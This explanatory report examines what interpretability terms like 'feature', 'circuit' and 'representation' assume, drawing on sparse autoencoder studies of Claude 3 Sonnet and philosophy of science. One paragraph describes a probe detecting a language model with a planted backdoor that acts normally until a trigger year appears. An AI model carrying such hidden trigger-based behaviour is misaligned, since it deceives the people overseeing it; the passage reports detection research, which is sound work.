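# Theoretical assumptions in the vocabulary of neural network interpretability

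## What interpretability researchers measure inside a neural network

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI. Engineers design the training process, which sets a network's internal numbers, often billions of them, but nobody can tell what those numbers do just by looking at them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the branch called mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers in this branch report their results in a small vocabulary, chiefly "feature", "latent", "circuit", "mechanism" and "representation", and these words often imply more than the researchers measured.

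One finding from 2024 is a good example. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, recorded activity from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet and trained a second, much simpler network to rebuild that activity from a dictionary of about 34 million learned entries. The result for one of these entries can be told in two ways:

- Entry 31164353 of a dictionary fitted to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet takes its highest values on text about the Golden Gate Bridge.
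- Claude 3 Sonnet has a Golden Gate Bridge feature.

The first is close to a plain record of the measurement. The second is close to Anthropic's public summary, with its phrase "the features we found in Sonnet". Three things separate the two.

Saying that a model "has" a Golden Gate Bridge feature treats an entry in the dictionary as part of the model. But the dictionary is a separate object, and the researchers chose its size. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three dictionaries of different sizes. The smallest had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. It isn't obvious which of these, if any, is the number of San Francisco features in the model itself.

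The name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the entry's strongest activations but not the rest. A second language model scored about a thousand texts on which the entry was active, from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). Texts with the strongest activations scored high, while those with weak activations included some about other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one reader's notes on the LessWrong forum, points out that Anthropic's own scoring rates the median text on which the entry is active as irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues were not much concerned by this because the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, which is a fair reason to focus on them.

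The word "feature", as most researchers use it, also suggests that the model uses the thing it refers to. There is some evidence for this. When the researchers held the entry at ten times its highest recorded value, the model's replies began to describe the speaker as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the entry can change the model's behaviour, but it is weak evidence about what the entry does at the values it takes on ordinary text.

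All three of these additions may well be true, but each is a theoretical commitment, because it goes beyond what anyone measured and must be true of the network for a word to apply to it.

### Activations and directions

A neural network is a series of layers, each made of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers a network computes at a given layer for a given input, so they change with the input. Nearly everything described below is based on activations.

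Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector is simply a sum:

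$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector. The attention parts move information between token positions, and the MLP parts are ordinary neurons that work on one position at a time. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

In theory, no single coordinate of the residual stream has special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model with identical outputs. Researchers therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis. The neurons inside an MLP layer are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so it makes sense to ask what a particular neuron responds to. In practice, individual coordinates of the residual stream do stand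 out in trained transformers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm.

If coordinates aren't the natural thing to look at, researchers look at directions. A direction is a vector $v$ in the space of a layer's activations. The dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along it, and adding a multiple of $v$ to $h$ moves the activation along it. In a toy layer with two coordinates, the activation (3, 4) measures 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and 0 along (0.8, −0.6). Both measurements are correct. The network produces the activation, but a researcher or a researcher's tool chooses the direction from infinitely many.

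### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

The weights $W$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new examples, the property can be read off the activations, but this doesn't show that the network itself uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that later layers may ignore the information, and that the probe may have learned something merely correlated with the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a partial check, in which the same probe is trained on random labels. The gap between its accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on the random ones gives some idea of how much of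 its success comes from its own capacity to memorise.

The survey also describes a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built for a model with a planted backdoor. The model behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, such as the year 2024 in place of 2023. They averaged the model's activations on a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer yes and once with no, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Activations along that direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%. They attributed this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. That doesn't matter if the probe is only used as an alarm, but it is a problem for the claim that the model represents danger along this particular direction.

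To find out whether something in the network matters to the output, researchers change it and watch. Ablation removes it, by setting an activation to zero or to its average, or by subtracting whatever part of the activation lies along a chosen direction. Activation patching replaces it with the value from another run. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A researcher runs it on the same sentence about Italy, saves the activations at one layer and token, and copies them into the run about France. If the output moves towards "Rome", the activations at that spot made a difference. As a formula, the effect of some set of components $S$ on input $x$ is

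$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde{h}_S$ is the replacement activation and $M$ is a score, for instance how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome". The number depends on the replacement and on the score, and the researcher picks both.

Steering adds a vector to an activation $h$ instead of replacing the activation. The result is $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $v$ is often the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Holding the bridge entry at ten times its maximum was this general kind of intervention.

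These experiments give causal evidence, which probes alone can't, but they also have limits. If ablation changes nothing, the network may still use the information, because a second copy elsewhere can make up for the loss. If steering succeeds, the added vector may have changed several things at once or caused a computation that the network doesn't normally perform. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence but don't call it an explanation.

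Probing begins with a concept that a person already has in mind. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrast this with reverse engineering, which first breaks the network into parts and then asks what each part does. The most prominent tool for the breaking-up is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and this is what produced the bridge entry. An SAE has two steps. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of numbers, one for each entry in the dictionary:

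$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

Its decoder gives each entry $i$ a direction $W^{\text{dec}}_i$ in the original space and tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of those directions:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

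$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{\text{dec}}_i\|_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows in proportion to the value of each active entry, so training pushes most entries to zero on any given token. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the values and lengthening all the vectors to match, without making the dictionary sparser. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

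In the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, an average of fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

The formula has no term for bridges, for whether a person could make sense of an entry, or for what later layers do with the activations. A person or another language model labels an entry afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active. Templeton and colleagues call the objective a proxy for interpretability and write that it isn't clear what the "ground truth" objective would be.

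Because SAE training ignores the later layers, interventions can serve as an independent test of what it finds. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a prompt in which John says that he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels", and set each active dictionary entry to zero in turn. Two entries contributed most to the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". One was normally active where somebody expresses a wish to be alone, and the other on talk of grief and crying. Ranking the entries by how active they were gave a less useful list, which included one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be". An entry's activity and its effect on the output are separate measurements, and here they picked out partly different entries.

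### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Researchers need these tools because many single neurons have no clear function. Early work on image classifiers did find some neurons that seemed to have one, such as those that respond to curves, but many others respond to a mix of unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and cites another, in an image model, that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The neurons' responses are observed, but calling the inputs "unrelated" is a human judgement.

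The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions. This is possible if the features' directions need not be exactly perpendicular. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Features stored this way interfere, because activity along one direction also shows up weakly along others. If most input properties are absent most of the time, they rarely interfere with one another. A neuron would then look polysemantic because it contributes to many feature directions.

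Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this can happen. They trained tiny networks to compress five input properties, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were usually present, the network represented the two most important in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a signal of 1 along one of them reads as about 0.31 along each neighbour and −0.81 along each of the other two. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, leaving only the smaller positive ones as interference.

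Superposition is nevertheless still a hypothesis about large language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models, and four years later Barez and colleagues still do not class superposition as an established fact.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A to D, each of which is followed by a different token. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it comes on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. This isn't superposition, because A and B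 share one direction instead of each having its own. Bricken and colleagues also trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still hard to interpret.

The success of SAEs doesn't settle the question either. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary methods can find interpretable entries even where there is no superposition. The claim itself is also hard to test, because that requires comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions. The number of dimensions is known, but Templeton and colleagues say that they have no estimate of how many features Sonnet contains and don't know how they would tell if they had found them all.

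The table sets the five words beside the measurements that usually stand behind them. "Circuit" and "mechanism" often rest on the same experiments.

| Word | Common meaning in the field | Raw measurement it usually rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | An interpretable property that the network encodes, often as a direction | The inputs that score highest along a direction or on a dictionary entry, sometimes with the effect of steering along it |
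| Latent | One entry of an SAE's dictionary, with its activation | The encoder's output for that entry on each token |
| Circuit | A part of the network's computation that produces a given behaviour | The change in an output score when researchers ablate or patch components or the connections between them |
| Mechanism | The organised parts and steps that produce a behaviour | The same ablation and patching scores, together with the researchers' account of what each part does |
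| Representation | An internal state that carries information about something | The accuracy of a probe on the activations, sometimes with the effect of an intervention |

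## How a scientific term can assume a theory

It is normal in science for a word to describe more than was observed. A nurse who records a temperature of 39 °C has seen a column of mercury end beside a mark. Treating that mark as the patient's temperature depends on claims about how mercury expands and how closely the thermometer follows the patient's temperature. If those claims were false, the reading would be worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) points out that the reading depends on such claims even if the person using the thermometer has never thought about them. Philosophers call an observation or a term theory-laden when its content depends on a theory that people have already accepted.

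### What people see, what words mean and what instruments report

The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson introduced the term "theory-laden" in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) to describe seeing. He imagined two astronomers watching the sun rise, Kepler, who thought that the Earth moves round the Sun, and Tycho Brahe, who thought that the Sun moves round the Earth. Hanson argued that, in a sense, they do not see the same thing. Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, replies that Hanson conflated two meanings of "see". The same light reaches both men's eyes, but they think different things about it.

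Expectations can distort what people notice. In 1875 the physicist Arthur Worthington began drawing the splashes of falling drops as he saw them under a flashing light, and he drew neat, symmetrical ones. When he switched to photography in 1894, he found that the splashes were irregular. He had drawn some irregular splashes before then, but had dismissed them as accidents. Someone who names a dictionary entry after reading only the texts that fit best could make the same mistake.

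A different claim is that scientific terms get their meaning from theories. The French physicist Pierre Duhem held this view about the concepts of physics. Paul Feyerabend explicitly wrote in his 1962 essay "Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism" that a term's meaning depends on how a theory incorporates it. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, published the same year, Thomas Kuhn argued that theories shape both what scientists see and what they mean. On this view, someone who thinks heat is a fluid and someone who thinks it is the motion of molecules can both report a "temperature" but mean different things by it.

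Duhem also described how instruments depend on theory. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), he imagined a visitor to a laboratory who sees an iron bar swing and a mirror on it throw a band of light along a scale. When asked what he is doing, the physicist says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The visitor can see and describe the moving light, but he lacks the theory that connects it to the coil.

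A functional MRI scanner picks up radio signals from protons, software estimates blood oxygen from those signals, and researchers infer neural activity from that estimate. The coloured patches on the final image are evidence about neurons only if each step is sound.

### The gas that Priestley and Lavoisier shared

In the 1770s the English chemist Joseph Priestley believed, like most chemists of his day, that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. According to this theory, a candle under a glass jar goes out because the air in the jar has taken up as much phlogiston as it can hold. In 1774 Priestley heated red mercury oxide and collected a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly. He concluded that it was air with its phlogiston removed, and called it "dephlogisticated air". Antoine Lavoisier later called the same gas oxygen, and held that burning things take it up instead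 of giving off phlogiston.

Priestley and Lavoisier also used the same measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Priestley taught Lavoisier to run a gas sample into a graduated tube standing upside down in water, note the water level, add "nitrous air" (now called nitric oxide) and note the level again. Priestley took the change in level as a measure of the phlogiston in the gas. Lavoisier, after giving up phlogiston, took the change as a measure of free oxygen, but he reported the same water levels as Priestley.

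So the chemists' theories affected what their words meant, but not what they saw in the tube. The term "dephlogisticated air" contains the claim that something has been taken out of the gas. Their theories also affected what they could infer from the tube, because they needed a theory of what nitric oxide does to air to get from a water level to an amount of anything.

### Meaning from the theory or from the measurement

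Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap worked out exactly how a theory could give its terms meaning. Suppose we write a theory as one long sentence $TC$ containing observational terms $o_1, \dots, o_m$, such as "flame", and theoretical terms $t_1, \dots, t_n$, such as "phlogiston". Ramsey's proposal, from 1929, was to replace every theoretical term with a variable and claim only that something fills each place:

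$$TC^R = \exists X_1 \dots \exists X_n \; TC(o_1, \dots, o_m, X_1, \dots, X_n)$$

In a simple version of phlogiston theory, burning bodies release phlogiston, and a flame goes out when the surrounding gas can hold no more phlogiston. The theory's Ramsey sentence is "There is something that burning bodies release, and a flame goes out when the surrounding gas can hold no more of it." This sentence drops the word "phlogiston" but keeps every prediction about flames. *Theoretical Terms in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) states the general result that a theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same observational consequences.

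Carnap added a second sentence, $TC^R \rightarrow TC$. In the example, this means "If anything does all this, phlogiston does." The Ramsey sentence then contains the theory's factual content, and the conditional is a rule for using the word "phlogiston". Together they are logically equivalent to the original theory. Carnap explained this in a 1959 lecture, first published in Psillos (2000), *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*.

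In the lecture, Carnap stressed that observation never completely fixes what a theoretical term means. Instructions for building and reading a thermometer tie "temperature" to things we can see, but an ordinary thermometer works only over a limited range. The rest of the term's meaning has to come from other methods and general laws, and physicists can add more of both later. Carnap treated replacing a theory with a radically different one as a change of language, after which someone must work out again which statements give meanings and which state facts.

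This creates a problem when a theory turns out to be partly wrong. If a term refers only to what fits its whole description, a single mistake in the description means the term refers to nothing. That seems right for "phlogiston" but too strict for "electron", which physicists kept through several changes of theory.

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman defined concepts by how they are measured, writing that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". This view, operationalism, protects a term's meaning from changes in theory, since the measurement stays the same whatever one thinks explains the result. But it splits concepts that we want to treat as one. Bridgman's own example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, was length. The distance to the moon can't be measured with a ruler, so it requires a different operation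 and would strictly be a different concept. PhilPapers lists this as one of the main problems with operationalism, which most philosophers now reject. Bridgman later stopped presenting it as a complete theory of meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*.

Another problem with Bridgman's rule is that it implies Priestley and Lavoisier had the same concept, and so nothing to disagree about, because they performed the same operation. But they did disagree, and Lavoisier was right.

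Interpretability uses both kinds of term. "Latent" is nearly operational, because it names an entry in one particular dictionary. On a strict reading, two dictionaries therefore can't contain the same latent, however similar their entries look, which is the problem Bridgman faced. "Feature" is more like one of Carnap's terms, because researchers keep revising their description of what it stands for.

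### Incommensurability

If theories give words their meaning, people with rival theories may be unable to compare them properly. Kuhn and Feyerabend called such theories incommensurable, a term from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. According to Kuhn, incommensurable theories differ in the problems they have to solve and in the meanings of words they share. Most fundamentally, he wrote, their supporters "practice their trades in different worlds". Feyerabend went further on evidence, arguing in 1965 that rival theories may not share a single observation statement, in which case no experiment could decide between them.

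The history doesn't bear this out very well. Norton argues that scientists can usually "wind back" from a disputed description to an earlier stage of the measurement that they can describe without using either theory. His best example is an experiment by Hippolyte Fizeau, who in 1851 measured the speed of light in flowing water. Light in still water travels at $c/n$, where $c$ is its speed in a vacuum and $n$ is the refractive index. When the water flows at speed $v$ in the same direction, one might expect the light to gain all of $v$. Fizeau found that it gains only part:

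$$\text{speed} \approx \frac{c}{n} + v\left(1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

For water, with $n$ about 1.33, the light gains roughly 44% of the water's speed. Fizeau thought the water partly dragged the ether, the medium light was supposed to travel through. Einstein obtained the same formula from his rule for combining velocities, without an ether. Both could use the result because it rests on measurements of the water's flow rate, the bending of light and the shift of an interference pattern.

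Norton accepts that we may never remove every theoretical term from a description, but he argues that we only need to remove the disputed ones. Priestley and Lavoisier could do this by reporting water levels. In interpretability it is unusually easy, since researchers can save every activation and run the network again. Anyone who doubts that Claude 3 Sonnet "has a Golden Gate Bridge feature" can go back to the value of that dictionary entry on each text, and then to the activations the dictionary was meant to reconstruct.

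### Reference, manipulation and phenomena

Winding back lets people compare theories, but it doesn't show whether a theoretical term refers to anything. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam suggested that a term can refer to a thing even when people describe that thing wrongly. In Kripke's version, somebody names a thing, and later speakers refer to it because they learned the name through a chain of speakers leading back to the naming. If "dephlogisticated air" is a name for the gas that Priestley collected, it refers to oxygen even though he was wrong about what the gas was.

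A purely causal account, though, counts too many terms as referring to something real. If chemists had introduced "phlogiston" as a name for whatever is responsible for burning, the name would refer to oxygen, and phlogiston would exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives further reasons for doubt: Kripke said little about how his account would apply to theoretical entities, science students learn terms from current textbooks and not from the original naming, and Putnam later abandoned his own version.

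On a mixed account of reference that Psillos published in 1999, a term refers to whatever satisfies the core of its causal description, even if other parts of the description are wrong. "Phlogiston" refers to nothing on this account, because the core of its description is a substance that leaves burning bodies, and no such substance exists. "Dephlogisticated air" is harder to classify. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that some of Priestley's uses of the term referred to oxygen, such as those about a gas he had breathed, while others depended on the phlogiston theory and referred to nothing.

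Ian Hacking's reply in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) relied less on descriptions. He became convinced that electrons are real because physicists used them as tools. In a search for free quarks, they sprayed electrons or positrons onto a small metal ball to change its charge, which doesn't require a complete or final theory of the electron. This is a good argument that the thing being manipulated exists, but a weaker argument for any particular description of it. Priestley manipulated his gas successfully even though he was wrong to think it was air with something removed. Steering experiments are open to the same objection, because a vector can reliably change a model's output even if the name a researcher gave it is wrong.

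Jim Bogen and Jim Woodward changed the question in 1988 by separating data from phenomena. Data are individual records, affected by the circumstances in which they were made. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerve fibres, his numbers depended on where he placed his electrodes and even on the footsteps of his teacher, A. V. Hill, on the stairs outside. Phenomena are stable patterns that researchers infer from data, such as the fact that lead melts at about 327.5 °C. No theory of lead predicts each thermometer reading, or needs to. Many disputes about evidence are therefore about causes, such as whether the nerve or the footsteps produced a reading, and not about the meanings of words.

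The distinction between data and phenomena is useful for neural networks. The value of one dictionary entry on one token is data. If a model treats San Francisco landmarks alike, that would be a phenomenon, and it should show up again with another dictionary, random seed or method. But inferring phenomena from data requires assumptions about what could have produced the data, so the distinction doesn't get rid of theory.

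### The version that survives

Theories can affect what people perceive, but people can often catch the resulting errors. In the 1920s Hans Pettersson's assistants reported faint flashes on a screen, supposedly from particles knocked out of certain elements, while Ernest Rutherford's laboratory saw none. James Chadwick visited and, without telling the assistants, sometimes set the equipment so that no particles could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate, and both laboratories rejected the data. Theories also affect what terms mean, but people can still argue productively if they can find a neutral description of the results.

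None of these replies refutes the claim about instruments. A reading measures something only if certain assumptions are true, however carefully the reading is described. Correct assumptions make a thermometer useful, but assumptions become a problem when they guarantee the answer. Robert Millikan designed his oil-drop experiment on the assumption that electric charge comes in equal units, but as Woodward pointed out, his measurements could still have shown that it doesn't.

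A sparse autoencoder's output is sparse and linear by design, so its form is not evidence that the network itself stores sparse, linear features. Reconstruction quality and interventions are better tests, because the reconstruction could have been poor and the interventions could have had no effect.

Astrophysicists face similar problems when they use general relativity to extract gravitational waves from noisy data and then test general relativity with the result. One check is to subtract the extracted signal and see whether the remainder looks like noise. Doboszewski and Elder (2025) list other strategies, such as weakening an assumption to see how much the result changes, or comparing the data with a specific rival theory. Interpretability researchers could do the same by varying the sparsity penalty or using a method that doesn't assume linearity.

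### Tools that seem free of theory

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is committed to the theory that features are sparse and linear. Some popular SAE designs also assume that a feature's activation is rarely both small and important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn against thinking that whatever an SAE finds comes from the network alone, which is an easy mistake to make because SAEs learn without labels. The wrong assumptions can make the whole task impossible, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that people who believe they are assuming nothing can very easily make wrong assumptions.

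Francesco Locatello and colleagues (2019) showed that without some assumption about the structure of the data, no unsupervised method can in general separate the factors that produced it. For example, if you draw many points on a sheet of paper, choosing the horizontal and vertical positions independently from the same bell curve, they form a round cloud. The cloud looks the same when you turn the sheet by any angle, so you can't tell from the points alone which two axes produced them. Separating the factors therefore requires an assumption, which for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is sparsity.

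The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how many researchers hold the mistaken belief. The people who built the best-known SAEs were fairly open about their assumptions. Templeton and colleagues, for example, called their training objective a proxy. The assumptions are easier to overlook later, when someone uses a ready-made dictionary and a list of labels.

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, finds the same attitude in other sciences that use machine learning and calls it the theory-free ideal, the belief that science should minimise or even eliminate theory and rely on data. Andrews distinguishes this from the reasonable advice not to use existing theory to settle the answer in advance. The ideal is unattainable because generalising from examples always takes assumptions. Even counting several events as instances of one phenomenon requires a concept of that phenomenon. Andrews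 also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible environment is equally likely, though the theorems' philosophical meaning is disputed.

The practical part of the argument relies on two case studies. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, used biological theory throughout. Its inputs included related sequences from other species, because parts of a protein that evolve together may be touching. Its training also penalised impossible bond geometry.

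In a contrasting case, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter (2021) tested a common method for displaying gene activity in single cells, which reduces data with many dimensions to a two-dimensional plot. They applied it to data with a known shape. The plot obscured the shape and added groupings that weren't in the data.

The comparison doesn't prove that theory made the difference, because AlphaFold also had known protein structures to learn from, while the biologists had no correct answers to check their plots against. SAEs are more like the plots, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Chari and Pachter's kind of test is therefore worth copying, by building a network with a known inner structure and checking whether the tool recovers it.

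### Five questions to ask of a term

Every term in this field assumes some theory, so it helps to ask what a particular term assumes. The five questions below are this report's own way of classifying those assumptions. A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others.

1. Does the term assume that the thing exists apart from the tool that found it? Priestley's gas did, whatever he called it. A dictionary entry might not, and one way to find out is to look for it with a different dictionary or a different method.

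2. Does it assume that this is the only correct way to divide the network? Something can be real without this being so. A country has both counties and river basins, and neither map is wrong. The three dictionaries that split San Francisco differently may be related in the same way.

3. Does it assume that the network uses the thing? If so, a probe's accuracy isn't enough, and the term needs support from interventions.

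4. Does it assume that the thing stands for something a person could name? A direction could have a large effect on the output and match no human concept.

5. Does it assume that the thing can be separated from the rest? Ablation is easiest to interpret if you can remove one part and leave the others as they were. Under superposition, interference between directions may make that impossible.

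## "Feature": a property of the input, a pattern in the network, or the output of a tool

In statistics and early machine learning, a feature is an input that a person chooses to give a model. Someone building a spam filter might make a table with columns for each email's length, its number of exclamation marks and whether it contains the word "free". Each column is a feature. Using the word this way requires hardly any theoretical assumptions, because the engineer made the columns and knows what is in them.

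Deep networks instead take in raw pixels or tokens, and training produces whatever intermediate quantities help with the task. Researchers called those quantities features too, but had to find out what these features were. Barez and colleagues trace the search back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn neurons that encode interpretable features of concepts. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the layers of an image classifier and found that early layers detected edges while deeper ones responded to more complex patterns. Soon afterwards, researchers working on text found individual neurons that tracked things like quotation marks, brackets and negation.

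### Any function of the input

The loosest definition comes from research on adversarial examples: images that somebody has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier get them wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a number:

$$f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}$$

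How furry an image looks is a feature on this definition, and so is any arbitrary formula applied to its pixels. They then pick out the features that help with classification. Suppose the correct label $y$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the most damaging small change $\delta$ to the image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

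Here $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are positive numbers. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

To find out whether non-robust features matter, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on altered photographs. For example, they changed a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until a standard model classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". They chose the target labels at random, so most of the labels look wrong to a person. Yet the new network did well on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. Almost nothing but the alterations connected the training images to their labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs.

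This is good evidence that classifiers can use patterns no person could name. Under this definition, though, a feature is a fact about the data, whether or not a network picks it up. Ilyas and colleagues use the word less strictly when they need the features of a particular classifier, which they take to be the activations in its second-to-last layer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), which follows their terminology, explicitly uses the word in both senses. It calls a feature "a property of a classifier" and adds that it will be useful to apply the word to the information in the input as well.

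*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether non-robust features are "real (useful) features", reasoning that a network should be able to learn good representations from real features alone. But Ilyas and colleagues had already defined non-robust features as useful features, so the question makes sense only if "feature" has a stricter meaning.

### A fundamental unit

The stricter meaning that caught on came from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which calls features "the fundamental unit of neural networks" and says they correspond to directions. Its glossary, however, uses the loose definition, "a scalar function of the input", and has a separate entry for a "meaningful feature", one that genuinely responds to a property people can put into words. The claim that most features in a network are meaningful was therefore empirical, and the paper calls it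 "deliberately speculative". The paper compares it to the biologist Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839, the third of which, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

Their best evidence concerned a family of neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1 that they thought detected curves. Images generated to excite one of these neurons as much as possible showed curves. The natural and artificial images that excited it contained curves at the right angle. When they slowly rotated an image, the neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. They could identify a method for detecting curves in the weights leading into these neurons, and the later neurons that used their output were for circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights by hand according to their account of how the neurons worked, and the resulting neurons behaved much like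 the originals.

This is much stronger evidence than a list of the texts that most strongly activate a dictionary entry, because it covers what the neurons respond to, how the network computes the response and what the network does with it. But the evidence comes from one family of neurons in an early layer, so extending the conclusion to everything in a network is a large step.

Some later writers took that step without noticing. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) reports that recent work "has demonstrated" that features are the fundamental computational units of networks, citing some of the same literature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes each input number in the toy experiments on superposition as a feature "capturing a real-world concept", although the numbers were synthetic data and didn't stand for anything.

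### Three definitions and what they assume

Elhage and colleagues discussed the problem directly in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and considered three definitions.

"Toy Models of Superposition" first considers defining a feature as any function of the input, but finds this too permissive. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of them, yet all three are functions of the input. The objection is reasonable, but it assumes that some functions are basic and others are composite, which is part of what researchers hope to discover.

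The next candidate definition of a feature was a property that humans can understand. It fitted all the examples given. But if AlphaFold had learned some important chemical structure that nobody yet understood, it would be odd to say that the structure wasn't a feature until a chemist worked it out. The definition also makes the number of features in a network depend on what the person examining it can understand.

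"Toy Models of Superposition" preferred to define a feature as a property that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing". This definition doesn't depend on human understanding, and it lets us interpret superposition as a small network imitating a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

This definition also assumes that the world divides naturally into properties before anyone trains a network, that different large networks learn the same properties (otherwise the word "reliably" is false), and that a network with plenty of room tends to give each property its own neuron. There is reason to doubt the last assumption, because the small networks that Bricken and colleagues trained without superposition still had neurons that responded to unrelated things.

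Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is "slightly circular". Suppose a huge network has a neuron that activates for both cats and cars. To decide whether the neuron is dedicated to one feature, "cat or car", or shared between two, we would already need to know what counts as one feature.

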